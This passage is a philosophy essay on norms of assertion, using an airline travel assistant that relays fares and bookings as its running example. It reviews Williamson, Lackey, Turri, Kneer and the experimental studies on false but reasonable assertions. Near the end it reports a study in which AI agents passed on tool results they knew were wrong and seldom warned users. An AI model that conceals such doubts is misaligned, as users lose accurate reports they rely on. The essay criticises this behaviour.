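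A good source can also produce a lucky answer. Suppose the assistant takes the fare for two passengers instead of one, €1,030, and multiplies it by a wrong refund rate of 40%. The calculator correctly returns 412, which is what the traveller is owed. Turri discusses a similar example in which Geno buys his mother a set of wrenches that he thinks are metric but are Imperial, and puts them in the garage. His mother's old metric set is also in the garage, under scrap metal in a garbage can, so Geno is right that there are metric wrenches there. Critics of the norm say that he doesn't know this but should still say it if someone asks. That may seem right because Geno has no idea that anything is wrong. The two errors behind the €412 cancel out, but they still matter to the traveller because she will get a wrong figure next time if only one of them recurs.

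The reverse case is a false answer from an excellent source. Turri gives the example of Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory. The inventory is extremely accurate but not perfect, and it lists a 1990 Rolex Submariner that she doesn't own. If she tells someone that she has one, her statement is reasonable but false. Similarly, the airline's fare page may have been right for years until this morning, when the airline withdrew free changes and forgot to update the page. An assistant that reads the page carefully and passes on its rule then states something false. Nobody can know a falsehood, so both statements break the norm.

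Defenders reply that a speaker can break a rule without being to blame. Turri compares such a speaker to a baker in a contest that allows only natural sugar. She buys a packet labelled "natural sugar", but the factory has filled it with artificial sweetener. She breaks the rules by using it, but nobody should criticise her for that. Critics object that this reply introduces two kinds of propriety where one seemed enough, or that it would excuse too much.

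A relayed statement may be wrong even when the assistant's operator has done everything right, and the traveller who receives it still needs a correction. A developer can't build an assistant that follows the norm just by telling it to assert only what it knows, because the assistant can't tell an error on an excellent page from a correct entry. The developer can, however, choose better sources and have the assistant check a second one when a mistake would have serious consequences.

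### Knowing something and nothing else about it

In *Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge* (2011), Lackey argues that someone can know something and not be in a position to assert it. Her best-known example is Matilda, an experienced oncologist with a patient named Derek. His scans arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Before the appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek flatly that he has pancreatic cancer.

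Matilda's knowledge is second-hand because it comes entirely from Nancy. It is isolated because she knows nothing else relevant to the diagnosis, such as the size of the tumour or why Nancy ruled out other conditions. Lackey thinks that Matilda knows Derek has cancer but shouldn't flatly assert it, since, as his oncologist, she ought to be able to explain the diagnosis at least in part. In *Norms of Assertion*, Carter and Gordon (2011) attribute the problem to her lack of understanding.

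The example does not refute Williamson's norm, "assert p only if you know p". A counterexample would be a proper assertion by someone who doesn't know, but Matilda does know, and on Lackey's view her assertion is improper. Her case counts against the principle that anyone who knows p is in a good enough epistemic position to assert it. Benton, in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, points out that one can hold that knowledge is necessary without holding that it is sufficient, because some conversations might also require certainty or a particular kind of evidence. But he allows that the example may be a problem for anyone who thinks, as Williamson does, that the knowledge norm is the only epistemic norm of assertion, since on that view Matilda has met every epistemic requirement.

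Many relaying systems resemble Matilda, such as an assistant that has only the booking agent's word for the seat. That assistant's other statements are less isolated, because it chose the inputs for the refund calculation and can look up the exceptions if it has the whole fare page in its context. An assistant that receives a one-line summary of the page from another agent is also in Matilda's position.

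Some defenders deny that Matilda knows. In *Knowledge and Assertion* (2020), Anderson argues that her evidence falls short of knowledge, and Mona Simion argues similarly. Their reply is stronger against the earlier version of the example, in which Nancy is a student, than against Lackey's 2016 version, in which Nancy is a very competent colleague.

Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, accept that Matilda knows and see nothing wrong with her assertion. They describe a haematologist, Sarah, whose laboratory sends her the underlying data only when a blood test is hard to interpret. In straightforward cases it sends just the result, because she would waste time reaching the same conclusion herself. It seems absurd that she may tell a patient he is anaemic only if his test was hard to interpret. Science works the same way. During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's chief medical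 officer, Chris Whitty, briefed the public on deaths, variants and vaccines, although other people had done most of the analysis.

They also argue that if Lackey were right, Matilda could tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer, since judging Nancy's reliability takes no expertise in oncology. She could add that if Nancy knows it, it is true. But she couldn't go on to tell him that he has cancer, even though this follows from what she has already said.

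Benton changes the case only by having Nancy, now a fellow oncologist, sit in on the appointment, where she can answer Derek's questions. Matilda knows what she knew before, but her assertion no longer seems improper. Benton concludes that Derek was entitled, at most, to have someone in the conversation who could explain the diagnosis, and that the fault didn't lie in Matilda's relation to it. Benton thinks that if Matilda had told Derek she hadn't reviewed the results and would go through them with him at a second appointment, any remaining resentment would be moral or professional. Lackey thinks Derek could still rightly resent being told so flatly.

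Benton's version is the most useful for systems that relay information. An assistant can't bring the airline's booking staff into the chat for every seat, but it can link to the booking record or hand the traveller over to someone who can answer questions. Either would help her much as Nancy's presence helps Derek, without the assistant learning anything more about the seat.

The listener's expectations matter too. Benton distinguishes a patient who wants Matilda's own opinion from one who would accept any qualified oncologist's. A traveller who asks about her seat presumably doesn't care about the assistant's own judgement, so second-hand knowledge should be fine. Someone who asks an AI system to assess her scans may think she is getting its own assessment. If it only repeats another system's one-word verdict, it misleads her about where the diagnosis came from, even if the diagnosis is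 correct.

Bird and Hills offer another explanation for why isolated knowledge can seem inadequate. In another of Lackey's examples, a NASA manager tells a congressional committee why the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, but he is only repeating what a co-worker told him. Bird and Hills think that the committee members learn the cause but don't know that they have learned it. They chose the witness for his technical credentials, which don't show whether he can tell a reliable informant from an unreliable one. The traveller is in the same position when she reads "your new seat is booked". She may know that she has a seat, if the message came reliably from the reservation system. But the flat sentence doesn't give its source, so she can't tell whether she knows.

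### Asserting on much weaker grounds

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue in *Assertion is Weak* that the knowledge norm is far too strict, because people may assert things they don't know, and sometimes things that are probably false. In one of their examples, Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that a friend will bring Indian food to dinner. When someone asks what the friend will bring, Liam answers "He'll bring Indian", and nobody finds this odd. In another, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have bought one each. On their view, a colleague may say "It'll be Claire" even though this is probably false.

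A claim can be improbable even when there is very good evidence for each part of it. If 98 people have accepted an invitation, and each has an independent 1% chance of not turning up, the probability that they all come is 0.99⁹⁸, or about 37%. Yet "ninety-eight" seems a fine answer to "How many guests will there be?"

Mandelkern and Dorst propose that people should say what they believe, and that belief takes little evidence. Speakers trade accuracy against informativeness. "He'll bring food of some kind" is safer than "He'll bring Indian", but useless to someone choosing the wine.

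The obvious reply is that these are predictions and guesses, which have looser rules than assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst ask how to tell them apart from assertions. If "assertion" just means a statement that requires knowledge, the knowledge norm is true by definition. They also note that a guess sounds as odd as any other statement when the speaker adds "but I don't know that". Their most extreme example is a game-show contestant who has just admitted that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started. The host tells her to guess, and she says "The war started in 1760." If that is an assertion, Moorean oddity can't show that assertion requires knowledge.

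Marsili's test distinguishes guesses from assertions without assuming the knowledge norm, because the game show contestant can fully answer "How do you know?" with "I was guessing". The test concerns what a speaker owes if challenged, and leaves open how much evidence she needed beforehand. It rules out the game show as a counterexample, but probably not Liam, who supports his claim by adding that Indian is the friend's favourite. Mandelkern and Dorst have the stronger argument about predictions like his, unless we accept a separate, weaker norm for predicting.

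This gives the assistant less freedom than it might seem. Mandelkern and Dorst think that standards vary with context and are low when everyone knows that little certainty is available. Whoever asked Liam about dinner knows that he can't look the answer up. But the traveller assumes that somebody has a record of her fare and seat, so an unhedged answer suggests that the assistant has consulted it. If the assistant is 55% confident that the seat is booked, it shouldn't tell her that the seat is booked, even on a weak view of assertion. It has more latitude with "Your flight will leave on time", which she will take as a forecast.

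## Saying only what is reasonable to believe

An assistant that reads the airline's fare page on the morning it goes out of date, and repeats the old fare, breaks the knowledge norm, however careful it was. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, defends a norm under which the assistant has done nothing wrong. She argues that a speaker can assert something without knowing it and deserve no criticism in any relevant sense. The claim only needs to be reasonable to believe.

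### Speaking for the evidence

Borges and Medeiros (2016) quote Lackey's two-part norm in *Unreasonable Selflessness*. You should assert p only if it is reasonable for you to believe p, and only if you would be asserting it at least partly because it is reasonable for you to believe. The second part rules out an airline clerk who, to get rid of a customer, tells him that changes are free without looking at the correct fare table on her desk.

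If it is reasonable for you to believe p on some evidence, you would be justified in believing p if you believed it on that evidence. Lackey adds that the evidence must make p objectively likely, so a source that merely looks trustworthy isn't enough. A counterfeit page with an airline's logo might convince everyone who sees it, but its fare rules aren't likely to be true. The airline's genuine page is a better source, even if it went out of date this morning, because such pages are usually right.

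This norm does not require the speaker to believe p. Lackey leaves belief out because of cases she calls selfless assertion, such as that of Stella, the creationist who teaches evolution. Another case is Sebastian, a paediatrician who has studied childhood vaccines and recognises that all the evidence shows no connection between them and autism. His daughter develops autism shortly after a vaccination, and in his grief he loses his conviction, though he realises that grief probably caused his doubts. When a patient's parents ask him about the rumours, he tells them that there is no connection.

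Both speakers are aware that their evidence supports what they assert, and they assert it for that reason. They withhold belief only for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as faith or grief. Lackey thinks they speak properly. If she is right and knowledge requires belief, they properly assert something they don't know, so the knowledge norm is false.

Borges and Medeiros try to show that selfless assertions are improper by Lackey's own standards. If Stella may assert "Modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*", and may also truthfully assert "I don't believe that they did", then it seems she may assert the two together as a Moorean sentence. By Lackey's definition, she would then be justified in believing that sentence if she believed it on her evidence, but Borges and Medeiros say she wouldn't be.

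They defend this last step by counting Stella's rejection of evolution as part of her evidence, which would make the probability of evolution zero. But Stella admits that her creationism doesn't rest on evidence, so it is odd to treat it as evidence. A simpler defence is that if Stella came to believe the whole sentence, she would believe its first half, and that would make the second half false.

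The argument also assumes that two proper assertions are always proper when joined, and Borges and Medeiros give a counterexample. A host with 150 confirmed guests can say of each guest that they will come, but shouldn't say that all 150 will. Borges and Medeiros reply that Lackey can't reject the assumption, because she accepts that Stella's Moorean sentence satisfies the norm. That is a problem for Lackey, but someone else could keep her norm and hold that Stella may assert either half of the sentence without the other.

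Lackey thinks Stella's Moorean sentence is odd because it would mislead her pupils, who came to learn biology and not to hear about her beliefs. Borges and Medeiros object that such sentences sound close to nonsense, not just confusing. But Lackey's explanation works rather well for an assistant. If the assistant has no beliefs, "Changes are free, but I don't believe that they are" is true whenever changes are free. The assistant still shouldn't write this, because the traveller would think it had found some reason for doubt.

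### A speaker without beliefs

If knowledge requires belief and the assistant has no beliefs, everything it asserts breaks the knowledge norm. A refund figure that it calculated from the fare conditions would be as improper as one it made up. Only the made-up figure would break Lackey's norm, which requires the evidence to support the claim but doesn't require the speaker to believe it.

But Lackey's examples don't show that a thing with no beliefs can assert. Stella and Sebastian have many beliefs, and each lacks only one belief that the evidence supports. One can accept everything Lackey says about them and still agree with Williams and Bayne that a speaker must at least be able to believe or disbelieve what she says.

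Lackey's definition also depends on whether the speaker would be justified if it believed p on its evidence, which is hard to interpret for a system that can't believe anything. We could ask instead whether a competent person with the same evidence would be justified in believing p. This is not quite her norm, but it still compares the claim with the evidence.

The requirement that the speaker assert p because it is reasonable is harder to adapt. The assistant's answer might change when the fare page changes without depending on whether the page is a good source. Suppose someone replaced the airline's page with an anonymous forum post in the same words. If the assistant stated the rule just as flatly, it had been stating the rule because its search returned it, not because the rule was reasonable to believe.

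It is also unclear which evidence counts. The assistant has the page in its context, but it may also have learned in training that the cheapest fares rarely allow free changes. We would expect a travel agent to use that knowledge, and there is no obvious reason to expect less of the assistant.

If the airline is speaking through the assistant, the airline's evidence presumably matters too. On the morning it withdrew free changes, its staff knew the page was wrong, so the statement was reasonable on the assistant's evidence but not on the airline's. If we considered only what the assistant had in its context, we would find nobody at fault, although the airline could have prevented the mistake by updating its page.

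A different problem is that Lackey's norm seems to allow "Your new seat is booked" if nearly all seat requests succeed, even when nobody has checked this traveller's booking. Borges and Medeiros note that it similarly allows a speaker to say of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose. The knowledge norm better explains why the traveller might object. A defender of Lackey could reply that saying the seat is booked, without qualification, misleads the traveller by suggesting that somebody has checked. That seems right, but the reply relies on a norm against misleading people, not on what is reasonable to believe.

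### An old page and a second page

Suppose the assistant has confirmed that the rule about free changes covers this traveller's fare, so the only doubt is whether the rule is current. Suppose also that the page was right when the airline wrote it, and that there is a 15% chance each year that the airline changes the rule. The probability that the rule still applies is then about 99% after a month (0.85^(1/12)) and about 61% after three years (0.85³).

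The page's wording is the same in both cases, so the assistant needs to consider the page's date. If the page is recent, the assistant can reasonably write "changes are free until 24 hours before departure". If it is the old one, the assistant should write something like "A fare page from three years ago allows free changes, but I haven't confirmed that this still applies", because the evidence fully supports that attributed statement.

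An assistant that never checks the date is a difficult case for Lackey's norm, which, as stated, concerns the evidence a speaker has and not the evidence it could easily get. Her requirement of objective likelihood helps a little, since undated fare pages may often be out of date, but it doesn't require the assistant to check. A duty to check would have to come from somewhere else, such as the traveller's dependence on the answer.

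Now suppose that the assistant opens a second page, which gives a change fee of €40. Let *r₁* be the probability that the first page is right about such rules and *r₂* the probability for the second. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right, and the assistant has nothing else to go on, the probability that the first page is right is

r₁(1 − r₂) / (r₁(1 − r₂) + r₂(1 − r₁)).

If the two pages are equally reliable, this comes to 50%, even if each is right 99% of the time. Before the assistant opened the second page, it had an excellent reason to state the rule, but now it has no more reason to state it than to deny it. If it states the rule anyway, it breaks Lackey's norm, even if changes turn out to be free.

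If the first page is right 95% of the time and the second 80%, the probability is about 83%. Lackey's definition doesn't specify whether that is high enough, or which figure to use for a page's reliability. The airline's pages may be right 95% of the time in general but much less often just after prices change, so the assistant's statement might be reasonable by the first figure and not by the second.

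Dates may resolve the conflict. If the page with free changes is three years old and the page with the fee is a month old, both were probably right when the airline published them, and the fee is the current rule. But if the conditions in force on the day of purchase govern the ticket, and the traveller bought hers before the change, the older page applies to her. To see this, the assistant has to understand what each page is about, and a reliability score for each wouldn't be enough.

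### Whether selfless speakers believe what they say

Lackey's argument depends on Stella and Sebastian not believing what they assert. Turri, in *Selfless Assertions*, tested whether ordinary people understand the stories that way. He gave 99 US residents a version of Sebastian's story that left out Lackey's statement that Sebastian doesn't believe or know what he tells the parents. One group rated whether Sebastian believes, "at least on some level", that there is no connection between vaccines and autism, and another rated whether he knows it. Across both groups, 89% agreed at least somewhat that he believes or knows it, and 84% agreed that he should tell the parents so.

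People can easily agree that someone believes something "on some level". When Turri left the phrase out in a second study of 51 people, 73% credited Sebastian with belief or knowledge and 67% thought he should make the statement. In a third study of 150 people, 81% thought that Stella believes, knows or recognises that humans evolved, and 87% thought she should say so to her pupils. In the fourth study, Turri told 50 people that Sebastian does not believe there is no connection, yet 80% agreed that on some level he does believe it, and 74% that he knows it.

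Turri concludes that selfless assertion gives no support to norms that don't require belief, and he sees no reason to pursue such norms further. The first conclusion is fair if it is limited to ordinary intuitions about Stella and Sebastian. But people who think Sebastian believes what he says haven't told us whether he could properly say it without believing it, so the studies remove some of Lackey's evidence without showing that she is wrong.

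Participants' answers about what Stella "should" say may also have reflected their moral opinions. In the third study, 82% of participants thought it would be bad not to tell schoolchildren that humans evolved, and the worse participants thought this was, the more strongly they agreed that Stella should tell them.

Turri explains his results partly by a general tendency to assume that people believe what they say, which psychologists have found even in very young children. His participants judged only human speakers, but if this tendency extends to machines, travellers may assume that the assistant believes its answers, whether or not it has beliefs.

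### Reasonable falsehoods

Reasonable but false statements offer a cleaner test, because the knowledge norm forbids them and Lackey's norm allows them. In one of the first such tests, Turri gave participants a story about Maria, whose excellent inventory lists a Rolex. When the inventory was wrong, over 80% of participants answered that Maria should not tell her guest that she has the watch, compared with 3% when it was right. *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* (Graham, 2023) reviews these results.

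Kneer (2018), in *The norm of assertion: Empirical data*, got very different results from 337 Americans. In his story, a friend on the phone asks June what time it is, and the platform clock shows 5:30. In one version, the clock has stopped and the time is really 4:18. Of the people asked whether June should say it was 5:30, 65% said yes, though only 21% thought she knew it was. When Kneer asked whether saying so was "appropriate" or "permitted", 85% said yes. In another version, the stopped clock happened to show the right time. Most people still denied that June knew it, but well over 90% accepted the statement on any of the three wordings.

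Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, extended the research to three countries, with questions in each country's language. The first study analysed answers from 461 people about a case in which Bob has good reason to think that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has switched to a German one. Asked whether Bob should say that she drives an American car, 80% of the Americans, 75% of the Germans and 83% of the Japanese said yes.

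The second study, with 575 people, is close to the case of a relayed statement. A woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he answers "gate 24". When he had read the gate number off the departure list, between 96% and 99% of participants in each country accepted his answer, although he didn't mention the list. When he was going on a hunch, only 12% of Americans, 7% of Germans and 2% of Japanese did. In both cases, most participants thought Carlos believed what he said, so sincere belief was not enough for them.

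Turri, in *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, objects to the answer options in Kneer's 2018 experiments. Participants could answer "yes" or "no" about whether Bob should make the statement, but for knowledge they had to choose between "really knows" and "merely believes". Turri thinks plain options lead some people to answer from Bob's point of view, while contrasting options make them consider how things really are. He gave 201 Americans the story about Jill's car with both kinds of options for both questions. When the statement was false, 93% said Bob "should" make it, but only 22% chose "actually should" over "only thinks he should". For knowledge, the figures were 60% and 2%.

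This is a good objection to comparing Kneer's two sets of answers directly. But even with matching options, more people thought that Bob should make the statement than thought that he knew it. The gap was 33 percentage points with the plain options and 20 with the contrasting ones. Turri emphasises that only 28% of people accepted the false statement without crediting Bob with knowledge, and he doesn't claim that the knowledge norm has no exceptions. The contrasting options also have a problem, because "only thinks he should" invites people to judge Bob by facts he doesn't have.

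The objection doesn't apply in the same way to Kneer's 2021 figures, because he didn't compare them with answers about knowledge. But the 80% may still have just been taking Bob's point of view rather than judging his statement.

### "Should" and "permitted"

In *No Knowledge Required*, Reuter and Brössel changed Maria's inventory to an electronic database that malfunctions and wrongly lists the Rolex. They asked some of their 213 participants whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch, and others whether she was permitted to. They also told only some participants that Maria knows the database is extremely accurate but not perfect. Participants could also answer "other / don't know", and the table leaves out the small share in each group who did.

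| Question | Maria knows the database is fallible | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should she say it? | Yes | 18.5% | 68.5% |
| Should she say it? | Not mentioned | 62.5% | 35.7% |
| Was she permitted to say it? | Yes | 76.9% | 13.8% |
| Was she permitted to say it? | Not mentioned | 87.8% | 8.2% |

One participant explained that Maria "has no reason to distrust what the machine is telling her". In another study, 91% of participants thought Maria was permitted to make a false statement that she had good reasons to believe. Only 26% thought she was permitted to make a true statement that went against her reasons.

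Turri (2021), in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, replies that Reuter and Brössel changed too many other details of the story. He repeated the original experiment with 210 people and removed only the sentence about the inventory's fallibility, which made no difference. Overall, 18.8% thought that Maria should make the statement when it was false, and 92.7% when it was true. This is strong evidence that mentioning fallibility doesn't explain the original result. But Turri kept the word "should", so his experiment doesn't address the complaint about wording.

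Graham thinks the wording is the crucial flaw. "You should take the motorway" can be advice about reaching a goal, without suggesting that other roads are forbidden. Graham reports experiments in which Marsili and Alex Wiegmann questioned people who had said that Maria should not claim to own the Rolex. When they had to choose what they meant, 64% answered that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth but would not violate any rule, and 35% that she would also violate a rule.

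Marsili and Wiegmann then had Maria make the false statement before asking whether she *should have* made it, so that people's answers could not be advice. This time 77.5% of 200 people said she should have. In *The distinctive "should" of assertability* (2017), Turri tried to separate the "should" of assertion from other kinds, and found that truth predicted people's answers better than morality, rationality or etiquette did. But truth is also Maria's aim, so this result fits Graham's interpretation as well as Turri's.

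Defenders of the knowledge norm can still say that people are confusing a permissible statement with an excusable one, and people do make such mistakes. In one of Turri's stories, Doreen is speeding because a mechanic accidentally left her speedometer reading too low. Only about half of the participants said she was doing anything incorrect, but over 90% agreed that she had broken a rule when they could add that she did so inadvertently. But when Marsili and Wiegmann offered the same choice to the 155 people who had sided with Maria, 139 answered that she hadn't broken the rules of conversation. With less technical wording, 74% of those who thought the statement permissible said she had done the right thing given her evidence, and 26% said she was excusable.

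This makes the excuse explanation hard to defend for most participants. But the ambiguity of "should" doesn't explain everything, because Kneer used the same word about speakers who hadn't yet spoken, and most people still accepted the false statement.

Graham concludes that the best assertions express knowledge, but that people are permitted to assert things on less than knowledge. An airline building an assistant is concerned with whether it will tell the traveller the correct fare. When someone reviews her complaint later, it makes more sense to ask whether the assistant's evidence permitted its answer. The assistant may have been permitted to repeat a false statement from a reliable page, but the airline still needs to correct it.

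One of Turri's findings is awkward for Lackey's view even if Graham is right. In a second experiment, Turri asked 399 people whether Maria's evidence justified her in thinking or saying that she had the watch. When the inventory was wrong and people had plain answer options, 71% said the evidence justified her in thinking it, but only 40% said it justified her in saying it. If people set a higher standard for saying something than for thinking it, "reasonable to believe" may be too low a standard for assertion.

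### Standards for machines

All of these experiments concern human speakers. In *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)*, the University of Graz describes a project, now led by Markus Kneer, on what people expect of AI systems in conversation. The researchers plan to study several languages and cultures, and to examine whether expectations depend on the system's role, the complexity of its model and the stakes. The project runs from 2025 to 2028, according to the University of Zurich's project page.

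The most relevant results are not yet out. HERA's *NIHAI*, a summary from a European network of humanities funders, lists the studies comparing norms of assertion for chatbots and people as ongoing, with papers in preparation. So the project has not yet shown whether people would give an assistant the same latitude they give Carlos or Maria.

HERA reports four other papers from the project. In one, Kneer and Viehoff found that people judge AI systems and humans by different moral standards. Faced with difficult trade-offs, participants were more likely to say that an AI should choose the fair option even if it doesn't produce the greatest overall benefit. Kneer, Loi and Christen compared trust in AI with trust in a human expert of equal ability, and found that how well people calibrate their trust depends heavily on the subject. Both results count against assuming that people apply the same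 standards to humans and machines, though neither shows what an AI system needs before it may state something as fact.

Kürthy and Kneer's study of fake news is more relevant to relayed statements. People were more likely to call something fake news if it was false, and also if it deceived them about its source. The deception could matter even when the content was true. This suggests a traveller might object if an assistant presented a blogger's summary of a fare rule as the airline's own page, even if the rule was correct. A flat statement that names no source is a milder case, and the study doesn't settle how people would judge it.

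In *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, Yuan, Allott and Kissine are testing whether people are more likely to believe an AI or a human. Participants first judge whether general-knowledge statements are true. They then see conflicting answers from a generative AI and a human, and choose which one they agree with. Some learn that the AI is more accurate, others that the human is, and the rest get no information about accuracy. The researchers have completed a baseline study with 100 people and used it to select 28 statements. They have not yet reported results for the main experiment, which is designed for 180 people.

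Even a clear result wouldn't settle which norm people apply, since people can believe a speaker who shouldn't have made the claim. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study with the same limitation. An AI's arguments weakened conspiracy beliefs by about 12 percentage points, whether or not people thought they were talking to a machine.

It would be risky to apply the figures for Carlos and Maria to an airline's assistant without direct comparisons. Participants excused Maria because she couldn't have known that her database was malfunctioning. Carlos was a passenger helping a stranger and had no control over the departure list. An airline controls both its assistant and its fare page, so people might accept "changes are free" from a passenger who had read the outdated page but reject it from the assistant. Researchers could test this by showing people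 the same page and sentence and varying only whether a passenger, an airline clerk or the airline's assistant passes it on.

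## Norms that look to the listener's reliance

Suppose a passenger and an airline's assistant each repeat the same outdated page to someone who is about to act on the answer. If people would forgive the passenger more readily, the reason may be a difference in what each speaker owes the listener, since both have the same evidence. Several philosophers look for the norm of assertion in what speakers owe their listeners.

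### Giving one's word

On the assurance view of testimony, which Richard Moran defends, someone who tells you that it's raining takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. This gives you a reason to believe her that evidence such as wet footprints in the hall can't give. If the footprints turn out to come from a spilled bucket, nobody has let you down. You could also treat her words as evidence, by working out how often people like her are right, but then you wouldn't be taking her word for it.

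Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. Suppose a woman tells a man who needs the time that it's noon, and he gives her answer no weight. She may feel slighted, as she wouldn't if he had overheard her telling somebody else. According to Hinchman, she intends him to become entitled to believe that it's noon simply by recognising that she intends this. If he accepts the invitation and somebody later challenges him about the time, he can ask her for a reason, and if she has none, she has misled him. A bystander could criticise her for speaking without grounds but couldn't complain of being misled in this way.

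Hinchman allows that the man doesn't slight her if he doubts only her watch, or the word of a third person she relies on. Likewise, a traveller who reads "The booking agent reports that your seat is booked" can doubt the agent and still trust the assistant. She can't do this if she reads "Your new seat is booked", because she doesn't know that an agent is involved.

Not every assertion has an addressee, so Hinchman's *Assertion and Testimony* treats telling as the basic case and proposes that you should assert something only when you could give a potential addressee warrant to believe it on your word. Hinchman also thinks trust can be reasonable without evidence that the speaker is trustworthy, as long as the listener would stop trusting her if there were signs that she wasn't. If you believe your spouse will fetch the children only because you have reviewed the record of past pickups, you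 aren't simply trusting your spouse.

This account of reasonable trust works well between people who can see each other hesitate, but less well when an assistant relays a fare from a three-year-old page and omits the date, which is the kind of sign a traveller would react to.

### Whose needs set the standard

In *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (2013), Hinchman argues that a speaker should meet the standard of evidence that the listener's situation calls for, even when her own calls for a different one. In one example, Sheila and Aaron are about to share a muffin. Sheila is allergic to nuts, while Aaron just dislikes the taste. She thinks the muffin very probably has no nuts, but she isn't confident enough to eat it herself. Aaron asks her about nuts as the door of his subway car is closing, and she tells him the muffin has none. Hinchman thinks she has answered properly, although she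 doesn't believe what she said and wouldn't be warranted in believing it. If he is right, both the knowledge norm and Lackey's norm are too strict.

In another of his cases, a man is happy to gossip that Ann's husband is having an affair. When he meets Ann, he finds he isn't entitled to tell her, because she has much more at stake. Perhaps he knows about the affair by the standard that suits gossip, but telling Ann requires a higher standard.

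These cases assume that how much evidence a belief needs depends on what is at stake for the believer. Someone who rejects that assumption can say that Sheila knows the muffin is safe but sensibly refuses to risk her life on it. Ann's friend may likewise know about the affair and hold back out of decency. The cases are therefore weaker as arguments against the knowledge norm than as descriptions of what considerate speakers do. Hinchman also says that Sheila should explain why her own standard is higher unless she has an excuse, such as the closing door or a good reason to keep her allergy private. An assistant typing an answer rarely has either kind of excuse.

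High stakes don't always call for more evidence. Hinchman imagines a man facing foreclosure who hopes the evening news will name his lottery ticket as the winner, so he won't load his furniture onto a neighbour's van that leaves within the hour. If he wrongly keeps hoping, rain will ruin most of his furniture, whereas wrongly giving up hope would waste only an afternoon's work. A friend at the television station has overheard someone refer to the winner as "she". That is thin evidence, but Hinchman thinks it entitles her to tell him that his ticket has lost. A friend who knows only the odds isn't entitled to say so, even to save the furniture, because she has no good reply when he asks why his ticket shouldn't be the winning one.

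Sanford Goldberg holds that the standard depends on what is mutually manifest, meaning that both parties know it and each knows that the other does. This includes what the listener needs the information for and how good the available information is likely to be. A pharmacist who tells a customer that two drugs are safe together has to meet a strict standard. Philosophers discussing free will have a looser one because they all know the question is unsettled. Goldberg's view also explains why Liam could say "He'll bring Indian" on a 55% chance, since the person who asked knew he was guessing.

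The two views can give different results when the listener keeps something to herself. If the traveller asks about changes without mentioning that she is about to book an expensive hotel, her need for certainty isn't mutually manifest, so Goldberg's standard doesn't change. On Hinchman's view, the assistant should respond to what it believes she needs, and it might have inferred the hotel booking from her earlier questions. Neither view requires it to guess everything, but unlike a printed fare table, an assistant can ask what she plans to do.

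### What a speaker owes afterwards

Commitment theories concern what a speaker commits herself to by speaking, rather than what she needs before she speaks, which is the concern of the knowledge norm and Lackey's norm. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, divides commitment theories into two kinds.

Peirce's theory is about liability. His model is the affidavit, in which a person swears before an official that something is true and suffers the consequences if it isn't. In everyday assertion, the penalty for being wrong is some loss of one's reputation for truthfulness. This penalty is modest, and Shapiro points out that it needn't include compensating anyone who believed the speaker. A traveller who has lost money would presumably want more than damage to the assistant's reputation.

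Weiner (2020), in *A credibility backed norm for testimony*, bases a norm on the same kind of penalty. Listeners may appropriately give less credence in future to a speaker who breaks it, because false or unjustified testimony weakens the reason her later testimony gives them to believe her.

Brandom's theory is about duties within a conversation. Like Marsili, he holds that someone who asserts p must defend it or take it back when challenged, but he adds that she licenses others to repeat it. Shapiro prefers this kind of theory because liability alone doesn't seem to create a duty to give reasons. A detective who says "I'll eat my hat if Smith isn't guilty" is liable if Smith is innocent, but if you ask her for evidence, she can answer "Just wait and you'll see."

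On either kind of theory, the commitment lasts until the speaker withdraws the assertion. Suppose the assistant tells the traveller on Monday that her seat is booked, and the airline rejects the request on Tuesday. If the company behind the assistant learns of this and does nothing, it is still committed to Monday's statement. The knowledge norm and Lackey's norm, as stated, don't cover this failure to withdraw the statement, because the assistant said nothing on Tuesday.

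Brandom's licence to repeat a claim also makes relaying riskier than it looks. The booking agent licenses the assistant to say that the seat is booked, and the assistant licenses the traveller to tell her sister, who drives to the airport to meet her. If the seat turns out not to be booked, each of them has to pass on the correction, so somebody must have kept track of who received the original message.

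### What the family asks of a relaying system

Under a reliance-responsive norm, a speaker should assert p only in a way that takes account of how the listener will foreseeably rely on it. "Reliance-responsive" here describes a family of views, not an established theory of assertion. Clark (2024), in *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness*, uses the term for a kind of trustworthiness in organisations. On Clark's account, someone who offers her own reliability to another person as a reason to act takes on an obligation to make sure it is a good reason. Assurance theorists give a similar account of what happens when one person tells another something.

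The travel assistant should first judge what the traveller will do with the answer. A traveller comparing fares for next summer needs only a rough version of the rule about changes, but one who is about to move her flight needs the version for her own ticket. The assistant should then check the claim as far as her plans require, or attribute it if it can't check. If she asks "How do you know?", it should be able to show her the page or the calculation. If the claim later turns out to be wrong, somebody should tell her.

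In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plausible but wrong results from a web search, a code executor and another language model acting as a sub-agent. On average, agents adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time with every tool, and 68% of the time with web search. Some agents questioned the result in their reasoning and even wrote down the correct answer, but still passed on the wrong one. They rarely warned the user of the conflict.

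A clerk who did that would have broken almost any norm of assertion. The breach of a reliance-responsive norm is especially clear, because the agent had produced the doubt the user needed and left it out of the answer. When prompted to verify results, the agents adopted fewer wrong ones with all three tools and largely kept their accuracy when the tools were right.

### When a check is worth its cost

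A simple rule can illustrate how much checking such a norm requires, although neither Hinchman nor Goldberg proposes a formula. Let *P* be the probability that p is true, *L* the listener's loss if she relies on p and it is false, and *c* the cost of a check that would reveal the error. The assistant should state p flatly, without checking, only if

(1 − *P*) × *L* < *c*.

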